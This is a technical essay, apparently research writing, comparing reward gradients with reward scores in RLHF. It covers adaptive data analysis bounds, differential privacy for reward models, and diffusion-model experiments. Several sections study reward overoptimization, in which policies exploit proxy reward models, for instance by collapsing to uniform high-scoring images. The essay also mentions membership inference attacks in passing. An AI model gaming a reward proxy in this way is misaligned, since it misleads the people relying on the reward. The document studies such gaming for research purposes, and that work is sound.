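A score measures how good one response is. A reward gradient also shows which small changes to that response would raise the score, and by how much. If a response consists of d numbers, one gradient contains about as much information as d + 1 scores, yet computing it takes only a few times as much work as computing a single score. In experiments with image generators, gradient access made training 25 to 200 times as efficient, so counting reward evaluations can make a training run look much smaller than it is. It is less clear whether gradients do more damage than scores once both have raised the proxy reward by the same amount.

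### Three kinds of gradient

Training with PPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimization) already uses a gradient, but not one of the reward model. The policy gradient is the derivative of the average score with respect to the policy's parameters θ. Training estimates it from

E[r(x, y) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x)]

where ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) is the change in the parameters that makes the response y more likely. The algorithm computes this from the policy alone and multiplies it by the score. The reward model contributes one number per response, so a person or a program could take its place.

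The pathwise gradient does differentiate the reward model. Suppose the policy computes its response smoothly from the prompt and some random numbers u, so that y = f_θ(x, u). The derivative of the average score is then also equal to

E[(∂y/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_y r(x, y)]

Here ∇_y r is the reward gradient, which has one entry for each of the d numbers in the response. The other factor describes how the response changes with the policy's parameters.

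The third kind is the gradient of a loss over a sample. If f(w, z) is the loss of the parameters w on the data point z, this gradient is

(1/n) · [∇_w f(w, z₁) + … + ∇_w f(w, zₙ)]

In papers on adaptive data analysis, "gradient" usually means the gradient of the average loss over a dataset with respect to the model's parameters. Each coordinate is a sample mean, so a curator who returns the whole vector answers one statistical query per coordinate (after rescaling). Developers compute this gradient when they fit a reward model to comparisons, before any policy starts to query that model.

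A two-dimensional example shows how the policy-gradient estimate differs from the pathwise gradient. Let a response be the pair y = (θ₁ + u₁, θ₂ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are independent standard normal draws, and let the score be r(y) = 3y₁ + 4y₂. The true gradient of the expected score is (3, 4). For this policy, ∇_θ log π_θ(y) = u, so the policy-gradient estimate from one draw is the score times u. At θ = (0, 0), a draw of u = (1, −0.5) scores 1 and gives the estimate (1, −0.5), which has the wrong sign in the second coordinate. A second draw of (−0.2, 0.9) scores 3 and gives (−0.6, 2.7). The average of the two estimates is (0.2, 1.1). The pathwise gradient is (3, 4) on either draw.

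The policy gradient estimate also averages (3, 4) over many draws. But an estimate from one response has a root-mean-square error of 8.7, while the true gradient has a length of 5. Averaging over 300 responses reduces the error to a tenth of that length. For a linear score in d dimensions, reaching the same relative error takes 100(d + 1) responses.

The pathwise gradient loses its advantage if the reward is rough. Consider, for a single coordinate, the score r(y) = y + 0.01 · sin(1000y). The sine term never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. A pathwise estimate from one response then has a root-mean-square error of about 7, compared with 1.4 for the policy gradient. So the gradients can be inaccurate even if every score is guaranteed to be accurate to within α.

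### What one gradient is worth

An analyst with only score access can still estimate the gradient by scoring y, then scoring it again with a small amount added to one coordinate at a time. These d + 1 scores give approximate slopes for all d coordinates. An image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each has d = 786,432, so one gradient would take 786,433 reward evaluations. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for differentiating a neural network, computes all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass.

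There are cheaper ways to use scores. Zeroth-order optimization, which means optimizing with function values alone, can pick a random direction u, measure the slope along it with two scores, and move accordingly. If u is standard normal, the estimate (∇r · u)u is correct on average, but its mean squared length is d + 2 times that of the true gradient. Suppose the curvature of r is at most L. A step of size η then raises the score on average by at least

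η|∇r|² − (L/2) · η² · (d + 2)|∇r|²

The best choice is η = 1/(L(d + 2)), which guarantees a gain of |∇r|²/(2L(d + 2)). A step along the exact gradient guarantees |∇r|²/(2L). In the worst case, an analyst with only scores therefore needs about d times as many steps. If the score curves in only k directions, k + 2 replaces d + 2, so the factor can be far smaller than the number of pixels.

Gradients also reveal more about the reward model itself. If r is linear, one gradient gives all its slopes, while recovering them from scores takes d + 1 queries. Suppose instead that r is a two-layer network with h hidden units, each of which contributes nothing on one side of a boundary and a linear function on the other. Across a boundary, the gradient changes by exactly that unit's slopes, so subtracting the gradients on either side gives the unit up to a sign. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*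 (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses this in an algorithm that provably learns such a network, with a number of gradient queries that does not depend on d. Reconstruction from scores would generally take at least about h · d queries, because the network has about h · d parameters and each score is a single number. The proof doesn't extend to the deep networks used as reward models.

An analyst who has only scores can still fit a differentiable network to them and follow that network's gradient. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, describes such surrogates as a way to train on rewards that have no usable derivative. Fitting the surrogate to scores already received is post-processing and uses no further queries, but the surrogate's gradients are only as good as its fit.

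### The gradient of the kernel reward model

In the kernel reward model, where every score is an average of weights w(y, z) over the comparisons, the reward gradient is

∇r_S(y) = (1/n) · [∇_y w(y, z₁) + … + ∇_y w(y, zₙ)]

The gradient is a vector of d sample means. For a Gaussian kernel of width s, every coordinate of ∇_y w lies between −1.22/s and 1.22/s, so each can be rescaled into a statistical query. One gradient with respect to the image above therefore counts as 786,432 queries.

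But those queries all concern the same response, so they belong to a single round, and the query budget depends much more on the number of rounds than on the number of queries in each. Suppose a curator has a sample of 90,000 comparisons and uses a new part of it for each round, with an allowed error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%. By the formula for fresh data, the curator can answer about 200 adaptive requests for a single score, or about 83 for a whole gradient. Requesting gradients instead of scores reduces the number of rounds only by a factor of 2.4, although each gradient returns hundreds of thousands of times as many numbers.

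This formula limits the error in each coordinate separately, but optimization usually depends on the length of the whole error vector. If 786,432 coordinates are each off by 0.1, that length is about 89, and the gradient may point in a useless direction. For the Gaussian kernel, the length is small at every response simultaneously, by the same argument that bounds its scores. Its root-mean-square value is at most √(2/n)/s, or about 0.005/s for 90,000 comparisons. This bound holds regardless of d and the number of gradient queries, so gradient access does no special harm in this case.

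### How much data accurate gradients need

Without such a special structure, the sample size that theorems require usually grows with the dimension. Bassily and colleagues also studied an analyst who asks for the parameters that minimize a convex loss, such as those of the best-fitting linear model, instead of the mean of a function. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, a sample of √(dk)/α² is enough for k such adaptive requests, where d is the number of parameters. Their corresponding bound for k statistical queries is √k/α², so by these bounds, k minimization requests take as much data as dk statistical queries.

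Fish, Reyzin and Rubinstein (2017), in *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis*, run gradient descent through a curator that answers statistical queries. For each query, the curator computes the mean on a small random subset of the sample and adds noise. Using a random subset makes the answer more private because any given data point is probably left out. Solving k convex problems this way takes on the order of kd/α² gradient computations, again with a factor of d.

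In *Making Progress Based on False Discoveries*, Livni (2023) asks whether gradient descent needs accurate gradients. In his setting, each data point defines a convex loss with bounded slope, and the goal is to get within ε of the lowest average loss over the population. On the order of 1/ε² data points are enough in any number of dimensions, and gradient descent needs about as many steps. But the known proofs don't show that the gradients along the way are close to their population values. Keeping every gradient accurate takes more data.

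| What the curator must provide | Data points, without constants | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A near-optimal result, with no condition on the gradients | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Accurate gradients for gradient descent (lower bound, under two assumptions) | 1/ε^2.5 | 100,000 |
| Accurate gradients for any analyst (lower bound) | 1/ε³ | 1 million |
| Accurate gradients from fresh data at every step (sufficient) | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million |

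The proof of the bound for any analyst shows how one gradient can answer many queries. Livni gives each possible query q its own coordinate w(q) and defines the loss as the sum of w(q)² · (q(x) + 1)/4 over all queries. Its derivative with respect to w(q) is w(q) · (q(x) + 1)/2. An analyst who wants k answers sets those k coordinates to 1/√k and the rest to zero, then reads all k answers from one gradient. The analyst can therefore run about 1/ε² copies of Steinke and Ullman's fingerprinting attack in parallel, each on a separate share of the data. With n data points, each copy gets about nε² of them and succeeds after roughly n²ε⁴ rounds, the square of its share. Accurate answers for T rounds therefore require n to be at least on the order of √T/ε², which is 1/ε³ when T = 1/ε².

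That analyst is malicious, whereas gradient descent just follows the slope, so Livni builds the attack into the loss function. He takes the maximum of several linear functions, arranged so that each step moves the algorithm to a point that depends on the previous answer, and the gradient there answers the attack's next query. About 1/ε adaptive queries fit into one run, which leads to the bound of 1/ε^2.5. The bound assumes that the curator sees the loss only at the points the algorithm visits, and that the sample gradients at those points are close to the population gradients. Many natural algorithms violate the second assumption.

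This result weakens the argument that training algorithms are safer than the worst case because they don't intend to deceive. An ordinary algorithm can behave like a hostile analyst if the data and the loss have the wrong structure. Nobody has shown that preference data has this structure, and Livni's construction is highly artificial.

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each gradient from a single new data point, so its gradients are very inaccurate, yet after n steps its error is of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole sample can match this rate by taking about n² very small steps. With 10,000 data points, that is 100 million steps, each with an adaptive query for a whole gradient. For some distributions, the sample gradient is already wrong by a constant amount at the second step. The final result is still good because small steps make the algorithm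 less sensitive to any one data point.

Livni's result is less reassuring when a policy trains against a frozen reward model. Stochastic gradient descent works because each new data point brings an independent error, and these errors tend to cancel. A frozen reward model makes the same error every time the policy returns to the same kind of response, so the errors don't cancel. The result fits the earlier stage better, when developers train the reward model in a single pass through the comparisons, although it assumes a convex loss and a neural network's loss isn't convex.

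### Image generators trained with and without gradients

Most of the experimental evidence comes from image generators because their outputs are continuous. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each of about 50 steps. Every step is differentiable, so backpropagation can carry a reward gradient from the finished image through the steps to the model's parameters.

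*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses only the reward's score, not its gradient. Its method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as an action with a known probability and applies the policy gradient to the whole sequence. One experiment used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and the LAION aesthetics predictor, a small model trained on 176,000 human image ratings from 1 to 10, as the reward. Training shifted the outputs from realistic pictures to artistic drawings, which the predictor scores highly. Black and colleagues plotted reward against the number of reward queries because evaluations are often the limiting factor in practice. They chose not to study overoptimization.

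*ImageReward* (2023) introduced a reward model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, together with a gradient method called ReFL. ReFL stops denoising at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one step, and differentiates the reward through that prediction alone.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, scored the finished image instead. Their method, DRaFT, can differentiate through all 50 steps or only the last few. They report that it maximized the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. (Black and colleagues had rerun DDPO for them after a bug affected the original results.)

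If the factor of 200 applies to reward queries, DRaFT reached the same score with about 250. Suppose that the predictor's scores were sample means of its 176,000 ratings. At α = 0.05, the budget for exact answers, nα², would be 440 queries. DDPO exceeds this more than a hundredfold, while DRaFT appears to fit. But each of DRaFT's evaluations also returned a gradient. Counted as d + 1 scores each, for images of 512 × 512 pixels, 250 gradients are worth almost 200 million scores. A query budget that counts evaluations would approve the run that extracted more information. (These figures are not from the paper.)

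*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares a gradient method, AlignProp, with DDPO and reward-weighted regression, which trains the model to imitate its own images, giving more weight to those with high scores. The rewards came from the aesthetics predictor and Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), which was trained on about 798,000 human choices. The table gives average rewards after 100 epochs of training.

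| Method | Access | Aesthetic score, training animals | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPSv2, training prompts | HPSv2, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | None | 5.73 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 2.86 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Scores | 6.21 | 6.04 | 2.81 | 2.91 |
| DDPO | Scores | 7.18 | 6.82 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | Gradients | 8.94 | 8.71 | 3.30 | 3.32 |

AlignProp was also 25 times as data-efficient as DDPO, and reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, compared with about 23 hours for DDPO on the same hardware. Backpropagation only doubled the compute needed for a training step. Memory was the bigger obstacle, because storing every intermediate result would have taken about a terabyte. Training a small set of added parameters and recomputing intermediate results when needed reduced this to 15 gigabytes.

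On prompts with animals outside the training list, AlignProp kept 96% of its gain in aesthetic score, and DDPO kept 81% of its smaller gain. Gradient access therefore didn't cause overfitting to the training prompts, even though there were only 50.

Human raters can reveal flaws in the reward model that testing on new prompts can't. Prabhudesai and colleagues showed raters pairs of images from models trained on HPSv2 and collected 500 responses for each question. Raters judged AlignProp's image to be of better quality 82% of the time against DDPO and 71% against ReFL, and more consistent with the prompt 64% and 65% of the time, respectively. At this stage of training, the method that had raised the proxy reward most was also the one raters preferred.

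The gradient methods failed visibly when pushed further. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through all 50 steps every time, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They solved this by stopping the backward pass at a random step. Clark and colleagues' models improved at first but later collapsed to very similar images with high scores. In a larger run on several rewards, their model sometimes drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple style. They found that shrinking the learned change to the parameters after training reduced such effects better than a KL penalty or early stopping did.

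The two teams disagree about how many steps to differentiate through. Clark and colleagues got the best results from the last step alone, and their analysis suggests that gradients grow out of control over longer chains. Prabhudesai and colleagues got an HPSv2 score of 2.91 with the last step alone, 3.14 with ten steps, and 3.30 with a random number of steps up to 50. Both teams found that always differentiating through the entire chain gave worse results than differentiating through fewer steps.

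### Gradients and scores at equal proxy reward

None of this shows that gradients cause more overoptimization than scores, because the gradient methods also reached higher proxy rewards. A fair test would compare policies that reached the same proxy reward.

In a simple linear model, a reward gradient raises proxy reward faster than reward scores alone, but both yield the same gold reward on average at equal proxy reward. The model assumes that gold reward and the proxy's error are both linear in the response, with perpendicular gradients of equal length. A step along the proxy's gradient then raises gold reward and error equally, as does choosing the highest-scoring of many normally distributed responses, on average. Any difference at equal proxy reward must therefore come from something the linear model leaves out, such as a narrow peak in the error that a gradient can climb but random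 samples rarely hit.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came closest to this test in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one reward model, scored its images with another, and plotted the second score against the first, which allows a comparison at any level of the training reward. They trained on the aesthetics predictor and tested on ImageReward, trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore (another preference model), and did the reverse. If the second score falls or stalls while the first rises, the policy is probably exploiting its reward model.

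Zhang and colleagues consider methods based on reinforcement learning somewhat less prone to overoptimization than gradient methods, though they need more samples. But their experiments show that gradient access isn't the only cause of overoptimization. They ran DDPO with its usual 2 updates per epoch and again with 100. Both versions used only scores, yet the version with 100 updates learned from fewer queries and overoptimized more. At nearly the same aesthetic score, about 7, images from both AlignProp and DDPO had become uniform in style, background and lighting.

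TDPO, the paper's own method, did better than either in all three tests. It is a policy-gradient method with a critic, a small network that estimates a reward for each unfinished image. An improved version periodically resets the critic's active neurons. TDPO never differentiates the reward model with respect to the image, but its critic reuses the reward model's encoder, which turns an image into a list of features. Because the best method used more than the reward model's scores, the results don't rank the methods by how much of the reward model they used.

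The second reward model is also an imperfect measure. HPSv2 and the aesthetics predictor both build on CLIP, a network that relates images to text, so they may share errors that such a test can't detect. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT models trained on PickScore transferred fairly well to HPSv2, which could reflect real improvement, shared errors, or both.

A comparison at equal KL divergence would be harder to run. Black and colleagues note that the exact probability of a finished image under a diffusion model is intractable, although the probability of each denoising step is easy to compute. Any ceiling that depends only on the final policy's KL divergence applies equally to gradient and score access, so an accurate gradient can bring a policy closer to that ceiling in fewer steps but can't raise it.

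### Why text is harder

InstructGPT, the OpenAI summarizers and DeepSeek-R1 were all trained with PPO or GRPO, so their policy updates relied on scores. A pathwise gradient needs a response that changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, but a language model picks one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally switches it, so the derivative of the text is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switches. The policy gradient avoids this problem by differentiating the token probabilities, which do change smoothly.

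Reward models convert each token into a vector before processing it, so one can differentiate the score with respect to those vectors. The resulting gradient may point towards a vector that corresponds to no token. A common workaround is to give the reward model an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, but the reward model was not trained on such inputs.

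The gradient of a mixture's score can mislead training. Suppose two tokens have the vectors 0 and 1, and the reward model gives an input e the score 4e(1 − e), so both tokens score 0. A policy that picks the second token 10% of the time produces the mixture 0.1, which scores 0.36. The gradient pushes the policy towards an even split, where the mixture scores 1, although every text the policy can write still scores 0. Score access works better here because the average policy gradient is exactly zero. Another workaround scores the real token and uses the mixture only to compute the gradient, but that gradient is no longer correct on average.

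Diffusion language models may be an easier case if they keep the text as continuous vectors until a final step rounds them to tokens. The reward gradient could then pass through everything except the rounding. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest extending their method to such models.

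## Does holding the reward model's weights break the assumption of a curator?

Holding the reward model's weights doesn't by itself break the assumption of a curator. The data protected in the query-budget theorems are the comparisons used to train the reward model, and a developer who computes a score from the weights doesn't read those comparisons again. The theorems apply only if the weights reveal little enough about the comparisons, and that depends on the training method. Ordinary training puts no useful limit on how much the weights reveal, so the theorems don't cover the reward models developers use today. They would cover weights from sufficiently private training, or weights that fit into a few hundred bits.

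### The argument and its gap

The argument that weight access defeats the theorems runs as follows:

1. The theorems assume that everything the analyst learns about the sample comes from a curator.
2. A developer who holds the weights can compute any score or gradient without asking a curator.
3. The theorems therefore don't apply to training with weight access.

Premise 1 is only half of the assumption. In *Preserving Statistical Validity*, Dwork and colleagues also require that the analyst's only access to the sample be through a differentially private procedure. Without that requirement, a curator could control all access and still hand over the whole sample at the first request. Dwork and colleagues point out that answering queries exactly can also expose nearly the whole sample. An analyst can reconstruct it from exact answers to a number of queries proportional to n, all fixed in advance,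 and one more query is then enough to overfit.

Premise 2 is true, but the sample here is the set of comparisons, and only the program that fitted the reward model had access to it. That program can count as a curator that gives a single, very long answer, the weights. Whether the theorems apply then depends on what the weights reveal about the comparisons, which neither premise addresses.

### How much an answer may reveal

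A developer can use the weights to construct any number of functions φ of a comparison. For example, φ could equal 1 if the reward model ranks the two responses as the labeller did, and 0 otherwise. The sample mean of this φ is the reward model's accuracy on its training data, and the population mean is its accuracy on new comparisons. A developer who notices that the policy writes long answers might also check a φ that equals 1 if the labeller preferred the longer response, and 0 otherwise.

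Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, define the property the weights would need. A procedure generalizes robustly if, with high probability, nobody who receives its output can find a function whose sample mean and population mean differ by more than a chosen amount. Ordinary generalization requires only that the output's own accuracy be close on the sample and the population, so it allows an output that contains a copy of the training set. Anyone could use that copy to build a function that is 1 on the copied points and 0 elsewhere.

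*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* shows that such a guarantee can come from either differential privacy or description length, the number of bits needed to write down the output. Description length uses the same kind of counting as SparseValidate. An output of at most k bits can take at most 2^k values, each of which leads the analyst to some function. If each of these functions, fixed in advance, has at most a β chance of having a misleading sample mean, then the chance that the analyst ends up with a misleading one is at most 2^k · β.

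For n = 65,000 comparisons, about as many as OpenAI's summarizers had, and an allowed error of α = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives β = 2 · exp(−325). Since 325 nats are 469 bits, the total failure probability stays below 5% if the output has no more than about 460 bits. That is less than 60 characters of plain text. (The calculations with 65,000 comparisons are not in the papers.)

Dwork and colleagues unify the two approaches through max-information. The max-information between the sample S and an output Y is the smallest k such that, for every possible dataset s and output y,

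P[S = s | Y = y] ≤ 2^k · P[S = s]

If the max-information is k, seeing the output makes no dataset more than 2^k times as likely as it was before. An approximate version ignores exceptions with a total probability of β. Under this version, any event that would have probability p for an output fixed in advance has probability at most 2^k · p + β for the real output.

Max-information is a stricter measure than the mutual information that Russo and Zou used, which is an average. In the example above, the chance of a misleading function could still be about 1% with 10 bits of mutual information, but it is below 1 in 10¹³⁷ with 10 bits of max-information.

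Max-information adds up when several procedures read the same sample one after another, even if each depends on earlier results. Post-processing can't increase it. An output of k bits has approximate max-information of at most k + log₂(1/β). A procedure that is differentially private with parameter ε and δ = 0, called pure privacy, has at most

1.44 · [ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/β)/2)]

bits if the data points are independent. For 65,000 comparisons, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, this is 147 bits, well within the allowance. The privately trained weights themselves can be as long as the developer likes.

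### A curator who answers gradient queries

Gradient access alone doesn't stop the theorems from applying. A curator who holds the comparisons can add noise to each gradient before returning it, provided the gradient is an average over comparisons, as it is for the kernel reward model. The analyst sees only the noisy gradients, and anything it computes from them is post-processing.

The price per query is higher. Suppose each comparison contributes a vector of length at most 1 to a gradient with d coordinates, and the curator adds independent noise of size σ to every coordinate. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, so keeping it near α requires σ = α/√d. Each answer then causes a privacy loss of about √d/(nα), and k answers cause about √(dk)/(nα). This total must stay below about α, which gives

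k ≈ n²α⁴/d

With 65,000 comparisons and α = 0.05, the curator can answer about 26,000/d gradient queries, or about 26 if a response consists of 1,000 numbers (d = 1,000). The sample size that Bassily and colleagues proved sufficient for convex minimization depends on d and k in the same way.

This curator can't provide a neural reward model's gradient with respect to a response, because that gradient isn't an average over comparisons. But the gradient that developers use to fit the model is such an average, so the curator can provide a noisy version of it. At each step, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) shortens any comparison's gradient that exceeds a set length, averages the gradients over a batch, adds normally distributed noise, and updates the weights. The fitting program acts as the analyst and receives only these noisy gradients. The finished weights are post-processing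 of them, so a developer can publish the weights without further privacy loss.

### Weights from private or compressed training

Cho and Sun (2026) built a pipeline of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*. They wanted to protect people whose conversations appear in preference data, not to prevent overfitting. They froze a small language model, Gemma-2B-IT, and used DP-SGD to train a single linear layer that turns its internal features into a score. The policy stage uses the resulting reward model without using the comparisons again. They prove with one application of post-processing that the whole pipeline is as private as the reward model.

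In simulations, reading the data only once had practical advantages. Cho and Sun compared their method, which does this, with two alternatives. One splits the comparisons between a private reward model and a private policy update, and the other trains the policy privately on the comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong KL penalty, their policy fell short of the best possible one by 0.024. The alternatives fell short by 0.059 and 0.270 respectively, and both did worse than the untrained starting policy. With only 100 comparisons and a weak penalty, training the policy directly did better than their method, with a shortfall of 0.176 against 0.323.

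Cho and Sun also trained on 32,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The private reward model predicted 58.9% of held-out preferences at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. They suggest that the frozen features limited the accuracy more than the noise did.

Those values of ε are common in work on privacy but too large to guarantee generalization. Dwork and colleagues show that under pure differential privacy, ε = α is small enough to guarantee an error of α. For an error of 0.05, that means ε = 0.05, a tenth of the smallest value in the experiments. With 32,000 comparisons, the max-information formula guarantees sample means only to within about 0.25 at ε = 0.5, and it gives no guarantee at ε = 2. The reward model didn't necessarily overfit, since a linear layer may generalize well for other reasons.

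DP-SGD also doesn't provide pure privacy, because its normally distributed noise requires δ above zero. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) extended the max-information bound to this case, but the extended bound can fail with a probability of order n√(δ/ε). Cho and Sun used δ = 10⁻⁵, a typical choice. With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, the expression equals 143, which is useless as a bound on a probability. Lowering it to 0.01 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, if the omitted constant is 1. By the standard formula for normally distributed noise, this takes only about 60% more noise. A guarantee on average error is easier to get. The argument that replaces one data point at a time limits the average gap between sample and population means to e^ε − 1 + δ, or about 0.051 at ε = 0.05, even with δ = 10⁻⁵.

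Training at ε = 0.05 may increase the policy's shortfall only slightly. The shortfall that Cho and Sun prove for their policy has a statistical part of order d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons, and a privacy part of order d/(n²ε²), which is 1/(nε²) times the statistical part. With 32,000 comparisons and ε = 0.05, that ratio is 1/80, so privacy would add about 1% to the shortfall. This estimate leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and it assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in the features.

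Where the noise is added also matters. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) studies a setting in which each labeller's choice is made private before the learner sees it. A standard method flips each choice at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.05, this flips almost 49% of the labels, so a 60–40 preference appears as 50.25–49.75. Measuring the preference as precisely as without the flips would take about 1,600 times as many comparisons. Flipping labels doesn't protect the prompts and responses, so someone could still construct a function that recognizes the sample by its texts.

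Private training must also come before other uses of the comparisons. Rogers and colleagues construct a procedure with a short output and an (ε, δ)-private procedure that together reveal the entire dataset if the private one runs second and can use the first one's output. The bound assumes that the data points are independent draws, and this no longer holds once the short output is known. A developer who tests several designs on the comparisons and then trains the best one privately uses the data in this order. The construction is artificial, but it rules out a general guarantee for this order unless the privacy is pure (δ = 0).

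Even without noise, the weights can qualify if their description is short enough. An allowance of 460 bits fits 28 numbers of 16 bits each, and a reward model could differ from a public model in only 28 trainable numbers, much like the compressed policies of Zhu, Alur and Kang.

Cummings and colleagues prove that compression schemes also generalize robustly. A compression scheme looks at the whole sample but builds its output from a few data points. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains why these schemes generalize robustly by bounding what the output reveals about the other points. There are about 2⁴⁵⁹ ways to choose 38 comparisons out of 65,000, so a reward model fitted to 38 well-chosen comparisons would barely fit within the allowance. Cummings and colleagues also show that any learnable class of yes-or-no classifiers has a robustly generalizing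 learning method that needs little extra data. This suggests that robust generalization doesn't inherently require much more data, but standard neural-network training isn't such a method.

### Weights from ordinary training

A reward model the size of InstructGPT's has 6 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 10¹¹ bits, roughly 200 million times the allowance. Covering all of those bits by description length at α = 0.05 would take about 13 trillion comparisons.

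| Output | Upper limit on what it reveals about 65,000 comparisons | Within about 460 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from purely private training, ε = 0.05 | 147 bits | Yes |
| 28 parameters of 16 bits | 448 bits | Yes |
| Weights from purely private training, ε = 0.5 | 12,000 bits | No |
| Linear layer with 2,000 parameters of 16 bits | 32,000 bits | No |
| 6 billion parameters of 16 bits | About 10¹¹ bits | No |

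These limits are upper bounds, and a file of 10¹¹ bits may contain less information than that about the comparisons. Most of it may reflect the text used to train the underlying language model. The 65,000 labels contain at most 65,000 bits, which is still about 140 times the allowance. If each comparison takes 10,000 bits of text, the weights also have room for about 150 copies of the whole dataset. Ordinary training doesn't prevent them from storing parts of it.

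A privacy attack can show that weights fail to generalize robustly. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model to guess whether a given record was in its training data. Let φ be 1 when the attacker guesses yes and 0 otherwise. If the attacker says yes to 60% of the training comparisons and 50% of new ones, φ has a sample mean of 0.6 and a population mean of 0.5. The gap of 0.1 exceeds α = 0.05, so the weights don't generalize robustly at that level. Cho and Sun cite successful membership inference attacks on modern models, and other attacks that extracted training text. A failed attack would prove little, since a better one might succeed.

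With ordinary weights, the theorem's hypothesis fails and no query budget applies. The scores may still be accurate, as they are for the Gaussian kernel model. But someone who has that model's exact score function can work out which responses labellers preferred in the sample, except any that lost as often as they won, and define φ to be 1 on comparisons that one of those responses won. If responses rarely repeat, φ has a sample mean near 1 and a population mean near 0. The model therefore fails the test of robust generalization, although it is safe for a policy that uses only its scores.

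A similar result might be provable for a neural reward model, but only by using some property of that model. The bound based on the policy's KL divergence doesn't assume a curator either, so it still holds when the weights are available, though it limits only average error.

### What further evaluations add

Once the developer freezes the reward model, every score and gradient is post-processing of the weights, so even a billion evaluations reveal no more about the comparisons than the weights do. If the weights came from sufficiently private training, the privacy guarantee stays equally strong however many evaluations a run makes. Limiting evaluations doesn't provide that guarantee for weights that came from ordinary training.

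This changes how to interpret one million evaluations against a budget of nα². That budget applies when a curator goes back to the comparison data to answer each query. The developer of a frozen reward model used the comparison data once, to get the model, and then did a million calculations with it.

The number of evaluations still affects how far the policy searches. A longer search helped in one example from Cho and Sun. The prompt asked for an executive's phone number, and the preferred response in the dataset declined to give one. When the private reward model chose among 2 or 4 candidates, it picked an invented number. With 8, 16 or 32, it picked a refusal, because the larger sets contained better options. The extra evaluations were made without any loss of privacy.

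Training stops being post-processing if it reads the comparisons again. Ivison and colleagues took the prompts for policy training from the same datasets as the comparisons, so their policies had a second source of information about the sample. Choosing the best version of a policy by its agreement with the original comparisons would have the same effect. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons at every step, so the policy's own weights must be private or short.

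### If the policy receives only scores

One could object that the trainer's access to the weights doesn't matter if the policy has no access to them. In PPO or GRPO, the trainer's program holds the reward model and passes only scores to the algorithm that updates the policy. One could treat that program as the curator and the update algorithm as the analyst.

The objection is right that the theorems limit how much information reaches the analyst, not where the weights are stored. A developer could keep ordinary weights on the training machine and still satisfy the theorems by releasing very little information from them. But a typical run releases much more. One million 16-bit scores take up 16 million bits, about 35,000 times the allowance of 460 bits, and the first 28 scores use up nearly all of that allowance. Even if the program returned only one bit per response, such as whether the response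 beat a reference, the allowance would run out after about 460 responses.

The million scores might reveal much less than 16 million bits, since many are predictable from earlier ones, but no theorem guarantees this for an ordinary reward model. Switching from score access to weight access therefore loses no guarantee.

The trainer and the policy are also less separate in practice. The value functions in OpenAI's runs started from the reward model's weights, and developers pass further information to the policy when they inspect reward curves to set the KL penalty or decide when to stop.

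### If human judgement is what needs protection

Another objection is that privacy doesn't ensure what developers want, which is a policy that satisfies people. A reward model can reveal nothing about any comparison and still be a poor guide to what people want. In the extreme case, a reward model that gives every response the same score reveals nothing about the sample, so every theorem holds for it, but it is useless for training.

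This objection is correct. Differential privacy hides individual data points but preserves averages over the population of comparisons, so a private reward model will still learn a bias that most labellers share, such as a preference for long answers. For a neural reward model, the guarantee also doesn't cover individual scores, because they aren't sample means.

Treating people as the population makes the guarantee much weaker. With a sample of only about 40 InstructGPT labellers, even a single query fixed in advance has a 95% margin of error of about 0.21. Changing one labeller's judgements would change about 830 rankings, so a training run with ε = 0.05 per ranking would guarantee only ε = 41 per labeller, which is too large to protect them.

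Cho and Sun prove a result about the true reward under three further assumptions. Human choices must follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the true reward must be exactly linear in the frozen features, and no policy may produce any response more than C times as often as the starting policy does. Best-of-n sampling always meets the last condition with C = n. The ideal policy under a KL penalty meets it if the reward is bounded and the penalty is strong enough. Linearity is much harder to justify because it fails whenever the frozen features miss something that people care about.

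## Can a curator be placed between the policy and the reward?

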